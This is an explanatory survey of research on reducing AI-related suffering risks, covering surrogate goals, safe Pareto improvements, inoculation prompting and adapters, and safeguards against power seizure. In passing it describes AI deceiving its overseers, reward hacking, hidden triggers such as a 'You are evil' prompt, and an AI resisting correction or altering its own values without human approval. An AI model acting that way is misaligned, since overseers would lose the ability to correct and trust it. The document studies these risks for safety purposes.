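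Striking this balance is hard when the two sides know different things. Baumann names private information as a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, and *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much carrying out each threat would harm it, for example by damaging its reputation. Suppose carrying out the real threat would harm one threatener by 4 units and the surrogate threat by 6, and the reverse is true for another threatener. If the target gives in equally often to both kinds of threat, the first threatener sticks to the real one. The second switches to the surrogate threat, which harms it less, so it has more reason to make threats than before. The target could get the first threatener to switch too by giving in more often to surrogate threats, but then both threateners would gain more from making threats.

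The surrogate goal must not distort the rest of the agent's behavior either. Platinum spheres of that exact size almost never occur, so Alice can ignore them in daily life. She could also arrange to care about them only when someone makes one to carry out a threat, but then she would need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers, which Baumann considers quite difficult. Another problem is that a threatener who wants more leverage might threaten both goals at once. Baumann suggests making the surrogate goal open-ended, so that Alice dreads larger spheres more. The threatener could then threaten a bigger sphere instead of also threatening her life.

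Surrogate goals are harder to use when a threat affects several people. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat involving a sphere puts pressure only on Alice, and Bob may still prefer to threaten her life. The family would have to coordinate on matching goals, which is hard when the choice of goal is arbitrary.

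Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who independently had a similar idea, doubted that such a goal would be stable. An agent that truly dreads platinum spheres has a reason to protect itself from threats about them, perhaps by adopting yet another surrogate goal or deleting the first one. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals, but admits it isn't clear how to build in this preference without blocking changes the agent should make.

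### Improving a game without predicting it

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), which changes how delegated agents play a game so that every party does at least as well as it would have in the original game, however that game would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the general theory with an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it.

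Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. By default, both countries raise an army, since a country without one could be invaded. If both commissions demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The parliaments trust their commissions' judgement but can't predict what the commissions will decide.

Each parliament can instead instruct its commission not to raise an army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, because an unarmed country would otherwise be defenseless against an armed one. Each entry below gives Aliceland's payoff first.

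| What the commissions choose | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the unarmed commissions must act on | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first two columns of payoffs are identical, so the commissions should make the same choices as before. The only difference is that a clash of demands now gives each country 1 instead of −3. If the chance of a clash is q, each country gains 4q on average. Suppose each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's only symmetric equilibrium. The chance of a clash is then 1 in 16, and the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to know q, since the new instruction can't leave either of them worse off.

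This conclusion rests on two assumptions. The first is that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that the presence of such options doesn't affect their choices. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way, even if the options have different names. Both assumptions are undemanding by the standards of game theory, but real negotiators might not satisfy them. For example, a commission that knows there will be no war might be bolder even though its instructions tell it not to be.

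An ordinary compromise would be simpler, but the parties may not agree on what would happen without it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both dare, they get −9 each. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each player 3 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve anyway, each expects to get 5 by daring and will refuse the coin toss.

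Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of playing the real game, after agreeing what each combination of answers will lead to. In their example, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. Nobody would normally concede, but the total is then 8, compared with 6 when one dares and the other swerves, and the players can divide it through payments. Under the agreement, a player who dares while the other swerves still gets 5, but the one who swerves gets 3 instead of 1. If both swerve, each gets 4. If both dare, a lottery decides between a crash and both swerving, with an average payoff of −2. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are unchanged and the players should write what they would have done in the real game. Neither can lose by agreeing, even though they disagree about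 who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, allowing such payments made SPIs substantially more frequent and larger than earlier methods did. SPIs are therefore not limited to a few carefully chosen examples, although random games may not resemble real conflicts. Finding an SPI can also be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one exists in their original setting is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem becomes much easier if the players can create new options for their delegates.

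Later papers apply the theory more widely. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that the other side can check afterwards, such as a promise to disarm, and *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers outsiders who can choose which game others play. DiGiovanni also describes an SPI in which AIs bargain as usual but, if they fail to agree, accept the outcome of a simulated war. He mentions single combat as a historical precedent, though he notes important differences. Letting two champions settle a battle could save many lives, but only if the losing side accepted the result.

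### Why someone might refuse a safe improvement

Agents might not all agree to use an SPI, even if everyone is better off when they all use one, because each also has to consider how its willingness to agree will affect the others. DiGiovanni gives an example in which A and B negotiate over the values of a future superintelligence. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They could keep these demands but agree that, if the demands clash, they will fight for control without doomsday devices. That would be better for both, as long as the demands stay the same.

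An agreement that reduces the harm from refused demands may encourage agents to take more risks, much as insurance can make drivers careless. Suppose B can have 50 for certain or demand 80, which A accepts 70% of the time. If B loses 100 when A refuses, the larger demand is worth 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 100 = 26 on average, so B settles for 50. If the agreement reduces that loss to 10, the larger demand is worth 56 − 3 = 53, so B demands 80. A may foresee this and reject the agreement.

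A could instead agree to take part only if B's demands are the same as they would have been if A had refused. DiGiovanni calls this participation independence. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires B's demands to be the same as if B had known from the beginning that A would refuse. If B demands 60% whether or not A takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had it known from the beginning that A would refuse, B meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

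B might also stay out of the agreement and bargain harder with A, perhaps because refusing makes B look tough. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which agents would each choose to take part. Roughly, A offers a better fallback only to those who don't bargain harder against agents that use SPIs, so B would lose the fallback if it bargained harder to exploit it.

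Many SPIs may also be possible, and each side may insist on the one it likes best, which recreates the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each agent accept a set of fallback outcomes, none of which is better for the other side than getting everything it demanded, so accepting them doesn't reward excessive demands. Under their assumptions, the agents can find an outcome that both accept and that leaves neither worse off than if it had given in completely. This guarantee rules out catastrophes worse than surrender, but it is much weaker than a guarantee of a fair deal.

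The result assumes that the agents commit at the same time and can verify exactly how each other's strategies would have responded to a different strategy. Humans can rarely do this, and AI systems might not be able to either. DiGiovanni's agenda also acknowledges that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

Oesterheld points out another gap in the justification. An SPI may be better than the default way of playing but not better than every alternative. Aliceland might prefer peaceful instructions to sending its commission off with an army, but it might do even better by publicly committing to demand the desert whatever happens. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by looking for changes that improve on any strategy the agents might start with.

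### Teaching a language model a surrogate goal

A sound theory helps only if developers can make an AI follow it. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible with language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In one example, someone threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves a local market. The surrogate threat is to burn $100 instead, which costs the threatener the same but doesn't hurt Bob. The model should give in to both threats equally often.

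The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with matching real and surrogate threats and compared four methods.

- They explained surrogate goals in the prompt and told the model to adopt one.
- They fine-tuned a model on surrogate threats paired with its usual responses to the matching real threats.
- They split the task into three separate prompts. The model first checked for a surrogate threat, then translated it into the matching real threat, and finally responded to the translation without seeing the original.
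- They used the same three steps but fine-tuned a model to do the translation.

Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step method worked about equally well, and far better than the simple prompt. The separate prompts matter because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in to it. The researchers also checked whether the models tried to stop people from burning money when nobody had made a threat, and whether they got worse at other tasks. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, while fine-tuning and simple prompting had strong undesirable effects in some tests.

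These results show that developers can get language models to treat two kinds of threat alike, at least when the only choices are to give in or refuse. However, all the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. The scenarios also test only the target's response, not whether another AI would believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threats, which is what would prevent the harm. If the target responds to both threats equally, the threatener has no reason to threaten to burn money rather than run advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the target slightly less willing to give in to real threats, but this could backfire against a threatener who ignores the surrogate goal.

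### Keeping the option open

An AI capable of causing a catastrophe through bargaining might well work out SPIs for itself. DiGiovanni accepts that AIs will probably use them without any special effort, but worries that people or early AI systems could rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war between AIs killed all humans, no one would be left to approve the surviving AI's adoption of a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni would add an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. He thinks this would add very little risk, although a misaligned AI might try to abuse any exception.

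Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. An AI that sets its demands first, knowing that its successor will have a surrogate goal, has little to lose from a failed negotiation and may demand too much. If it adopts the surrogate goal first, it will care about threats against that goal when it sets its demands, and so has a reason to be careful.

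The Center on Long-Term Risk published DiGiovanni's research agenda in April 2026, after a February workshop on what to ask of AI companies. The agenda is to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, study when agents would choose SPIs, and prepare AI systems to help with the research. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. He is also unsure how much researchers can learn about later systems by testing current ones.

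For now the Center wants companies to preserve the option of using SPIs where this takes little effort, and it isn't asking for large changes in how they train AI. It is cautious partly because promoting SPIs could backfire, a possibility it studied in 2025. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a first brief report on whether models are willing to make commitments that rule out SPIs, but says progress is slow because very few people are available to work on the agenda.

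## AI work that different value systems can support

Safe Pareto improvements could appeal to almost anyone whose AI may have to bargain. Most other AI work is harder to judge, because a project can make one route to a dystopian future less likely and another more likely. For example, an AI that reliably obeys its users won't take over the world by itself, but it would be a better tool for a cruel ruler.

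### Alignment

People with upside-focused views generally treat AI alignment as a priority, because a misaligned AI could kill everyone or use the stars for something worthless. People with downside-focused views have another reason to support it, because a misaligned AI might cause suffering through indifference.

Gloor argued in 2018 that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals. An AI with some concern for suffering might still use robots and simulations that could contain feeling minds, but it would run fewer or less detailed simulations and accept slightly less efficient robots if they were happier.

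This makes alignment look better than the earlier near-miss example suggested. In that example, better techniques raised the chance of a good outcome from 19% to 45% and cut the chance of plain failure from 80% to 50%, but they also raised the chance of a near miss from 1% to 5%. Someone who counted suffering ten times as heavily as happiness would have rejected them. But the example assumed that plain failure causes no suffering. Suppose it causes 20 units, a fifth as much as a near miss. The techniques then raise the expected value for this person from 19 − 10 × (16 + 1) = −151 to 45 − 10 × (10 + 5) = −105, so they should welcome them. The same holds whenever plain failure causes more than about 5 units of suffering, though nobody knows the real figure.

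Alignment can also go wrong because of what people ask for. Gloor imagines a distorted libertarianism in which everyone, including a few sadists, gets an astronomical share of resources to use as they like. Well-meaning people could also settle too early on a definition of suffering that leaves out, say, digital minds as simple as insects. An AI with random goals would ignore those minds too, but it would have less reason to create them. Humans like making things that seem alive and might fill space with simulated wildernesses and video game characters without noticing that some of them suffer.

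Gloor concluded that alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views when researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive when they take great care to avoid them. DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work is robustly positive for reducing s-risks. These judgements are compatible because DiGiovanni is assessing additional alignment work in general, while Gloor's more favorable verdict applies only to work chosen with the worst failures in mind.

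Altruists couldn't remove the danger of near misses by leaving the field, because AI companies would keep trying to align their systems for customers who want products that do as they ask. In a later essay, Gloor therefore suggested that altruists combine alignment with targeted work on s-risks, so that the combination reduces s-risks even if alignment alone might not. He expects the targeted work to affect s-risks more than general alignment work does, whether that general work raises or lowers them.

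Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, raises another objection that should worry both camps. He argues that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence gives people, including the power to create dangerous technologies, and that this danger remains even if no AI escapes control. If he is right, a technique that makes AI more obedient can lead to somebody misusing it sooner.

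### Designing for the worst failures

Some technical work aims directly at preventing s-risks. Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (2018) defines its subject as the search for designs that reliably avoid s-risks, whether or not the AI shares human values. Such an AI wouldn't create large amounts of suffering as a means to its goals. It also wouldn't make or carry out terrible threats, and other agents would have no reason to threaten it that way.

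This work includes fail-safe measures, which are meant to prevent a horrific outcome if alignment fails.

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (last updated in 2017), Yudkowsky calls a risk "hyperexistential" if the outcome would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that developers should keep an AI's design far from any that would lead to such an outcome, so that no simple mistake could turn one into the other.

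Suppose developers built an AI to maximize V, a complete account of human values. It would differ by only a minus sign from an AI that maximizes −V, which would create whatever humans would hate most. An extortionist could also use V to work out what to threaten.

As a decoy, developers might try making the AI regard one meaningless event as the worst thing possible, such as someone writing a particular string of characters on paper. If a fault then reversed its goals, it would fill the universe with pieces of paper bearing that string, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Extortionists would also threaten to write the string instead of threatening real harm, as with a surrogate goal.

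Yudkowsky doesn't think this would work. The AI would realize that the event is a danger only because its own goals single it out, and would leave the decoy out of its successor's goals. Developers could instead choose a harmless event that would happen now and then anyway. They would have to give it just enough weight that the AI spends a little effort preventing it without neglecting everything else.

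He prefers to leave the dangerous information out. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators hadn't approved. Its goals wouldn't need to describe fates worse than death, so reversing those goals wouldn't specify one. People training the AI on labeled examples could give death and everything worse the same "bad" label.

Developers can't keep such a distance from ordinary catastrophes. Yudkowsky points out that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it, just as a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34. Developers can only try to prevent such an error. But most simple goals would lead an AI to kill people, not torment them. Far fewer designs would lead to fates worse than death, so those designs are easier to stay away from.

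The principle is harder to apply to language models, which learn from human writing what people fear most. Developers can't easily keep that knowledge out of a model, though they might keep it from shaping the model's goals. The principle also conflicts with Gloor's first argument for alignment, because an AI with no goals about suffering has no reason to avoid causing it as a by-product. This matters little while the AI does small, supervised tasks but could matter enormously if it ran a civilization.

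Gloor suggests that people could first build a low-impact AI that prevents arms races and makes the world more stable, and leave the full account of human values until they have had more time to think. He also favors corrigible systems, which people can correct or shut down, because these give people longer to notice a flaw. Another option he likes is an AI that does what a human overseer would approve of after thinking about the situation for a very long time.

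Baumann's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* suggests combining many safety measures, even if each is unreliable, in the hope that at least one will work. He doubts that this would align an AI with human values, but thinks it may prevent the worst failures.

If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But if half of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, such as an AI that has learned to deceive its overseers, all three fail together about 5% of the time, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. Developers therefore gain more from a safeguard that fails for different reasons than from another copy of their best one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this problem of shared failures.

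Altruists may be more important for worst-case safety than for alignment. Baumann expects strong commercial pressure for AI that does what its users want, but little for precautions against s-risks. Like DiGiovanni, he also thinks worst-case safety may be easier than full alignment, unless the main difficulty is getting any reliable guarantee about an advanced AI's behavior.

A commenter on Baumann's essay questions whether the two kinds of work are separate, since Google uses the same search algorithms to answer unrelated queries. Baumann accepts that alignment techniques could in principle give an AI the goal of reducing s-risks, but he expects people to use them for human values or profit. Another commenter, who had earlier proposed fail-safe measures, now finds most of them too clumsy and prefers research on bargaining, threats and surrogate goals.

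People with upside-focused views have little reason to oppose any of this work. Baumann doesn't expect strong conflicts between worst-case safety and alignment, because designers can build in both. The main drawback for the upside-focused camp is that it takes up time researchers could have spent on alignment.

### Steering models away from spite and cruelty

An AI that is indifferent to humans might be disastrous, but a malicious one could be far worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* therefore aims to keep malicious traits from emerging in language models, which could reduce s-risks even if alignment fails. Taylor's earlier *Measurement Research Agenda*, from the same organization, focused on measuring the properties that make AI systems more likely to contribute to catastrophic conflict. The Center now puts more effort into understanding and steering how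 such traits arise.

Developers can't always train bad traits away directly. To teach a model never to cheat, for example, they would need tasks on which cheating is impossible. Otherwise, they might reward it for cheating without noticing. Shaping the model's persona may help instead. If a model learns to cheat without learning that it is the kind of character who cheats, the harm may stay small.

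In inoculation prompting, researchers instruct a model to behave badly while training it on bad examples, then remove the instruction after training. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behavior, training is less likely to change the model's character. Similarly, a child who plays a bully in a school play is less likely to become one than a child who is praised for real bullying.

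*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure computer code that had made models broadly misaligned in earlier studies. During training, they used a prompt that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model didn't show the broad misalignment without that prompt, but researchers could easily bring it back by telling the model "You are evil". Even "You write insecure code" brought it back to some degree.

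In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study in which inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90% in the training of production models. They also list the method's drawbacks. Telling a model to misbehave can lead it to explore worse strategies when it learns by trial and error. Some prompts that resemble the original instruction, or even mean the opposite, can trigger the bad behavior later. The method also fails if the model can't or won't follow the instruction.

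Their alternative replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small add-on that changes how a model behaves. They first train one adapter to produce only the unwanted trait. They then keep it attached and fixed while training a second adapter on data with both wanted and unwanted traits. The first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, so the second has less need to learn it. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

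In one of their experiments, the researchers trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained the first adapter on unrelated conversations whose answers another model had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned. The basic method and a variant that learns how strongly to apply the first adapter both reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did. With either method, the model kept about as much of its French as it did with inoculation prompting.

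Inoculation adapters also worked when prompts couldn't bring out the unwanted trait. In one test, a model trained on French answers scrambled with a cipher, so it never saw an ordinary French word during this training. With the adapters, it learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas inoculation prompting didn't stop it from learning the cipher. In another test, a model refused instructions to produce hate speech, so prompting gave no protection, but the adapters did.

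Riché and colleagues ran nine such experiments on models from five families. On average, their methods offered the best available trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, but the results are too uncertain to show how large the improvement is. The basic method suppressed unwanted traits strongly and left few hidden triggers. Some variants kept more of the wanted traits, but they generally suppressed the unwanted ones less and left more triggers.

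The unwanted traits in these experiments included flattery, hate speech and broad misalignment, but not spite or sadism. The Center on Long-Term Risk announced in mid-2026 that it would narrow its focus to malevolent personas, so tests of traits more relevant to s-risks may follow.

Inoculation could backfire because developers have to create the trait they want to avoid. Someone could steal a malicious adapter or leave it attached by mistake, and Yudkowsky wants small errors like that mistake kept far from catastrophe. Developers can reduce this danger by deleting the adapter, and a sadistic user could train one even if developers never did. Hidden triggers may be more serious, because a model could pass ordinary tests and still turn malicious in use.

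Developers could also give models better characters to imitate. Anthropic describes a language model as something like an actor who can play many characters, with the helpful assistant as the one users usually meet. On this account, stories about AI in the training data can influence how the model plays the assistant, so adding admirable AI characters could improve the assistant's character. People from either camp could support this, since both would benefit from a kinder and more honest assistant.

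All of this assumes that powerful AI will still have something like a persona. *A case for model persona research*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how this assumption could be wrong. Strong optimization might produce the same traits regardless of the persona developers started with, or a superintelligence might have a character too alien for human ideas about personality to apply. The essay calls the research "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. This is a reasonable bet for a small field, since no one can run experiments on systems that don't exist, but most of the risk may come from systems to which the experimental results don't apply.

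### Keeping a small group from seizing power

Better alignment makes safeguards against human misuse more important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cruel ruler has a 5% chance of gaining control of an advanced AI, and that better alignment raises the chance of the AI obeying whoever controls it from 40% to 80%. The chance of a cruel ruler having an obedient AI then doubles, from 2% to 4%. Halving the chance that such a ruler gains control would bring it back to 2% without sacrificing the benefits of better alignment for everyone else.

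DiGiovanni recommends that AI companies protect their systems better against hackers and add stronger checks and balances to their management. He also thinks that preventing s-risks caused by malevolent people may be easier than finding predictable ways to influence AI, because we understand people better than we understand future machines.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways of using AI to seize power, and different safeguards suit each one. To guard against an army of AI systems loyal to one leader, developers can train military systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. To guard against secret loyalties in AI systems, outside auditors can look for them, and companies can require several people to approve changes to training. If one group has exclusive access to the best systems, a company can give legislators, courts and other independent bodies access to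 comparable ones.

These safeguards carry risks. Giving more groups access to powerful AI gives more people the chance to misuse it for cyberattacks or weapons design. An AI that refuses orders it considers illegitimate may mistake a lawful attempt to correct it for such an order and resist. That would undermine corrigibility, which Gloor wants for other reasons. Developers could limit the conflict by letting the AI refuse to take part in a coup but never resist being shut down.

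Another idea is to keep malevolent people out of powerful positions. But *What is malevolence?* warns that they can be hard to recognize, partly because malevolent traits come in degrees and can exist alongside sincere moral convictions. A skilled manipulator might pass a personality test, and rivals could accuse each other of psychopathy to gain an advantage. Rules that apply to everyone, such as requiring two people to approve any change to a model's goals, don't depend on correctly identifying who is malevolent.

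Both camps have strong reasons to support such safeguards. A permanent tyranny could involve terrible suffering, and even a fairly comfortable one could lose most of the future's potential value. Many people who have never thought about the distant future would also support these safeguards because they want to live in a free country.

### Concern for digital minds

If AI systems can suffer, someone has to care enough to find out and prevent it. A few companies and research groups have started to take the possibility seriously. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic let two of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, in case the models have interests of their own. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy organization, listed AI wellbeing among its latest research topics in a June 2026 roundup (CAIS, 2026).

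Letting a model leave an abusive conversation costs a company little, so it makes sense even if the chance that the model can suffer is small. But it would do nothing about suffering during training, or in a system that never talks to anyone. A company could also cite this measure to avoid more expensive ones. Training models to report that they are content would be even worse, because it would destroy evidence about whether they suffer.

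A broader strategy is moral circle expansion, which means persuading people to care about more kinds of beings. Its supporters hope that a civilization that cares about animals and digital minds will protect them wherever it goes. But as DiGiovanni reports, Tomasik and Vinding have each argued that widening the circle might increase suffering. People who value digital minds may want to create many more of them, some of whom could be miserable.

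Suppose an indifferent civilization creates 1 billion digital minds as workers and 20% of them suffer severely, which makes 200 million victims. A caring civilization creates 100 billion because it thinks their lives are valuable, and only 1% suffer severely. That makes 1 billion victims, five times as many. Extending moral concern to digital minds increases the number of victims whenever it raises the population by a larger factor than it lowers the share who suffer severely. In this example, the population is 100 times larger and the share is 20 times smaller.

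An upside-focused person would probably prefer the caring civilization because it contains 99 billion happy minds, while the indifferent one contains at most 800 million. Someone focused on suffering might prefer the indifferent one. But if the caring civilization could reduce its share of victims to below 0.2%, it would have fewer victims and far more happiness, so nearly everyone could prefer it.

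Moral circle expansion could also make a near miss worse. An AI that tries to help every kind of mind but misunderstands what is good for them would harm far more beings than an AI that made the same mistake about humans alone.

DiGiovanni warns that campaigns promoting suffering-focused ethics directly might provoke people with other values into campaigning against them, so that the two efforts cancel out. They might also inspire someone to take drastic action with a poor understanding of the consequences. He recommends presenting neglected arguments and thought experiments in ways that open-minded people with different views would welcome. One candidate is the argument against pure retribution, the idea that making wrongdoers suffer is good in itself.

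A compromise between the two camps could focus on how people treat minds and leave open how many they should create. For example, both could support a ban on creating large numbers of minds without good evidence that they won't suffer severely. Upside-focused people would accept some delay, and downside-focused people would accept that a civilization meeting the standard could become very large.

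### Slower and more coordinated development

Coordination between AI companies would give them more time for every other safeguard, since companies in a race have little to spare. DiGiovanni points out that racing encourages developers to neglect precautions against unlikely disasters, since these precautions don't make the product better at ordinary tasks. Coordination also has a benefit that matters especially for s-risks. If rival companies agreed on common training standards, their AIs would be less likely to clash over what counts as a fair bargain.

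Gloor considers work on AI policy and strategy particularly valuable for downside-focused views, and thinks preventing an arms race would be exceptionally good from every perspective. Upside-focused people can usually accept a delay of a few decades. The delay would be much worse for people alive today whose diseases AI could have cured, and they may reasonably object.

In 2026, slowing AI development gained support from people who could act on it. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out in July. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam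 Altman said OpenAI would do the same. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

Governments have been more cautious. Axios reported later that month that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on very advanced AI. The American announcement also included a channel for communicating about AI incidents. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press described it as a way for companies to police themselves. Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI.

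These steps respond to fears about losing control of AI, its misuse and international rivalry. They aren't a policy on s-risks, but people worried about s-risks can still support them, because a communication channel or an independent evaluator could help with several kinds of disaster. An evaluator who checks only for cyberattacks and biological weapons, though, wouldn't notice a spiteful persona or a reckless approach to bargaining.

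Slowing down could also backfire. If only the careful companies slow down, less careful ones may take the lead. A worldwide limit would avoid this, but enforcing it might require an authority powerful enough to become a danger itself, especially if that authority kept the most advanced systems for itself. People who fear tyranny will therefore want any agreement to limit the enforcers as well as the companies.

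The two camps can cooperate on all of this work more easily than on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, which is of doubtful value to downside-focused people. The ratings below are rough judgements and, except where noted in the table, apply to work done with the dangers in the last column in mind.

| Work | What it could prevent | Downside-focused rating | Upside-focused rating | How it could backfire |
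|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Suffering caused by an indifferent AI; human extinction | About neutral by default, strongly positive with care | Very high | More near misses; better tools for cruel users |
| Worst-case safety | Near misses; terrible threats | Very high | Moderate, as insurance | An AI that overlooks suffering; safeguards that fail together |
| Steering personas | Spite and cruelty in AI systems | High if the methods carry over to later systems | Moderate to high | Hidden triggers; misuse of malicious adapters |
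| Safeguards against seizure of power | Lasting tyranny | High | High | Wider access to dangerous AI; an AI that resists correction |
| Concern for digital minds | Neglect and exploitation | High if it focuses on preventing suffering | High | Many more minds, and more victims among them |
| Slower, coordinated development | Reckless races; conflict between AIs | High | High if the delay is short | A lead for careless developers; too much power for enforcers |

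## Building a research community around the aim

Hardly anyone does this work mainly to prevent s-risks. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good with their careers, thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing them. The estimate is undated and leaves out people who study alignment or AI-enabled coups for other reasons.

Recent staff numbers suggest it is still roughly right. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* lists nine staff members, four research affiliates and, in 2026, eight summer fellows. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) reported having seven people in November 2025, equivalent to about five full-time staff. That makes 28 people in total, and independent researchers would add some more.

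### Money and training

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began in 2013 with unpaid volunteers and spent only $28,422 the following year, according to its *Transparency* (2026). Its *2025 Budget* set planned spending at about £1.5 million, including £880,000 for employees. This was much less than the year before, when its *Budget* for 2024 allowed for £2.8 million, with a median projection of £2.1 million (both years' figures exclude depreciation). CLR is funded by individual donors and by institutions that include Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland.

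The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has a much smaller budget. It used to be about $125,000 a year, and CRS expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026 after growing from three people to seven. When a reader remarked that some organizations would spend this on one salary, a co-founder explained that many of the seven work part-time, that pay is moderate, and that he doesn't need a regular salary. Individual donors provide all the money, according to *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

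Both organizations also train newcomers. CLR announced its first introductory seminar in December 2020, according to the list of posts in EA Forum's *S-risk* (2022). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fundamentals Program* now focuses on CLR's own research, and CLR recommends the CRS fellowship to people interested in other s-risk topics. CRS announced the second round of that fellowship in late 2025 and added a course, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Intro to Suffering-Focused Ethics*, in 2026.

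| Program | Organizer | Format | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer Research Fellowship | CLR | Research projects with mentors | 8 fellows, from June |
| SPI Fundamentals Program | CLR | 4 weeks online, 5–7 hours a week | Scheduled for August |
| S-risk Introductory Fellowship | CRS | 6 weeks online | From February |
| Intro to Suffering-Focused Ethics | CRS | 6 weekly discussions of 90 minutes | July and August, 50–60 places |

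### How the Center on Long-Term Risk changed course

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to work through other people in 2025, reasoning that many promising technical safeguards against s-risks would have to go through AI safety researchers, the leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes. Its *2025 Plans* set the goal of becoming known that year as a leader in one area of research that mattered for s-risks and that outsiders could also see the point of. The candidates were the personas of language models, the behavior of AI systems in long interactions with one another, and AI assistants for strategy research. CLR expected companies to neglect assistants for strategy research while building excellent ones for engineers.

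At the end of January, Jesse Clifton stepped down after five years as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In CLR's announcement (2025), he explained that he had become increasingly convinced that we are clueless about whether work aimed at s-risks reduces or increases expected suffering. The three other members of CLR's conceptual research team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton moved part-time to the grantmaker Polaris Ventures to lead its animal welfare grants, though he wasn't confident that this work avoids the same problem.

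This makes it harder to interpret MacAskill's report that many s-risk researchers consider themselves clueless. At CLR, the doubters were the people paid to think about the problem most abstractly. They may have understood the arguments best, or, as four close colleagues, they may have talked one another into a mistake. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously and conceded that the low probability of s-risks makes it hard to find actions that reliably help, but they still thought CLR should continue.

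Taylor, who had become interim research director, left for Forethought at the end of August. She announced the move in *Summer Update 2025* (Taylor, 2025), writing that she expected to do more good by working on other long-term priorities, largely because she doesn't hold a suffering-focused view.

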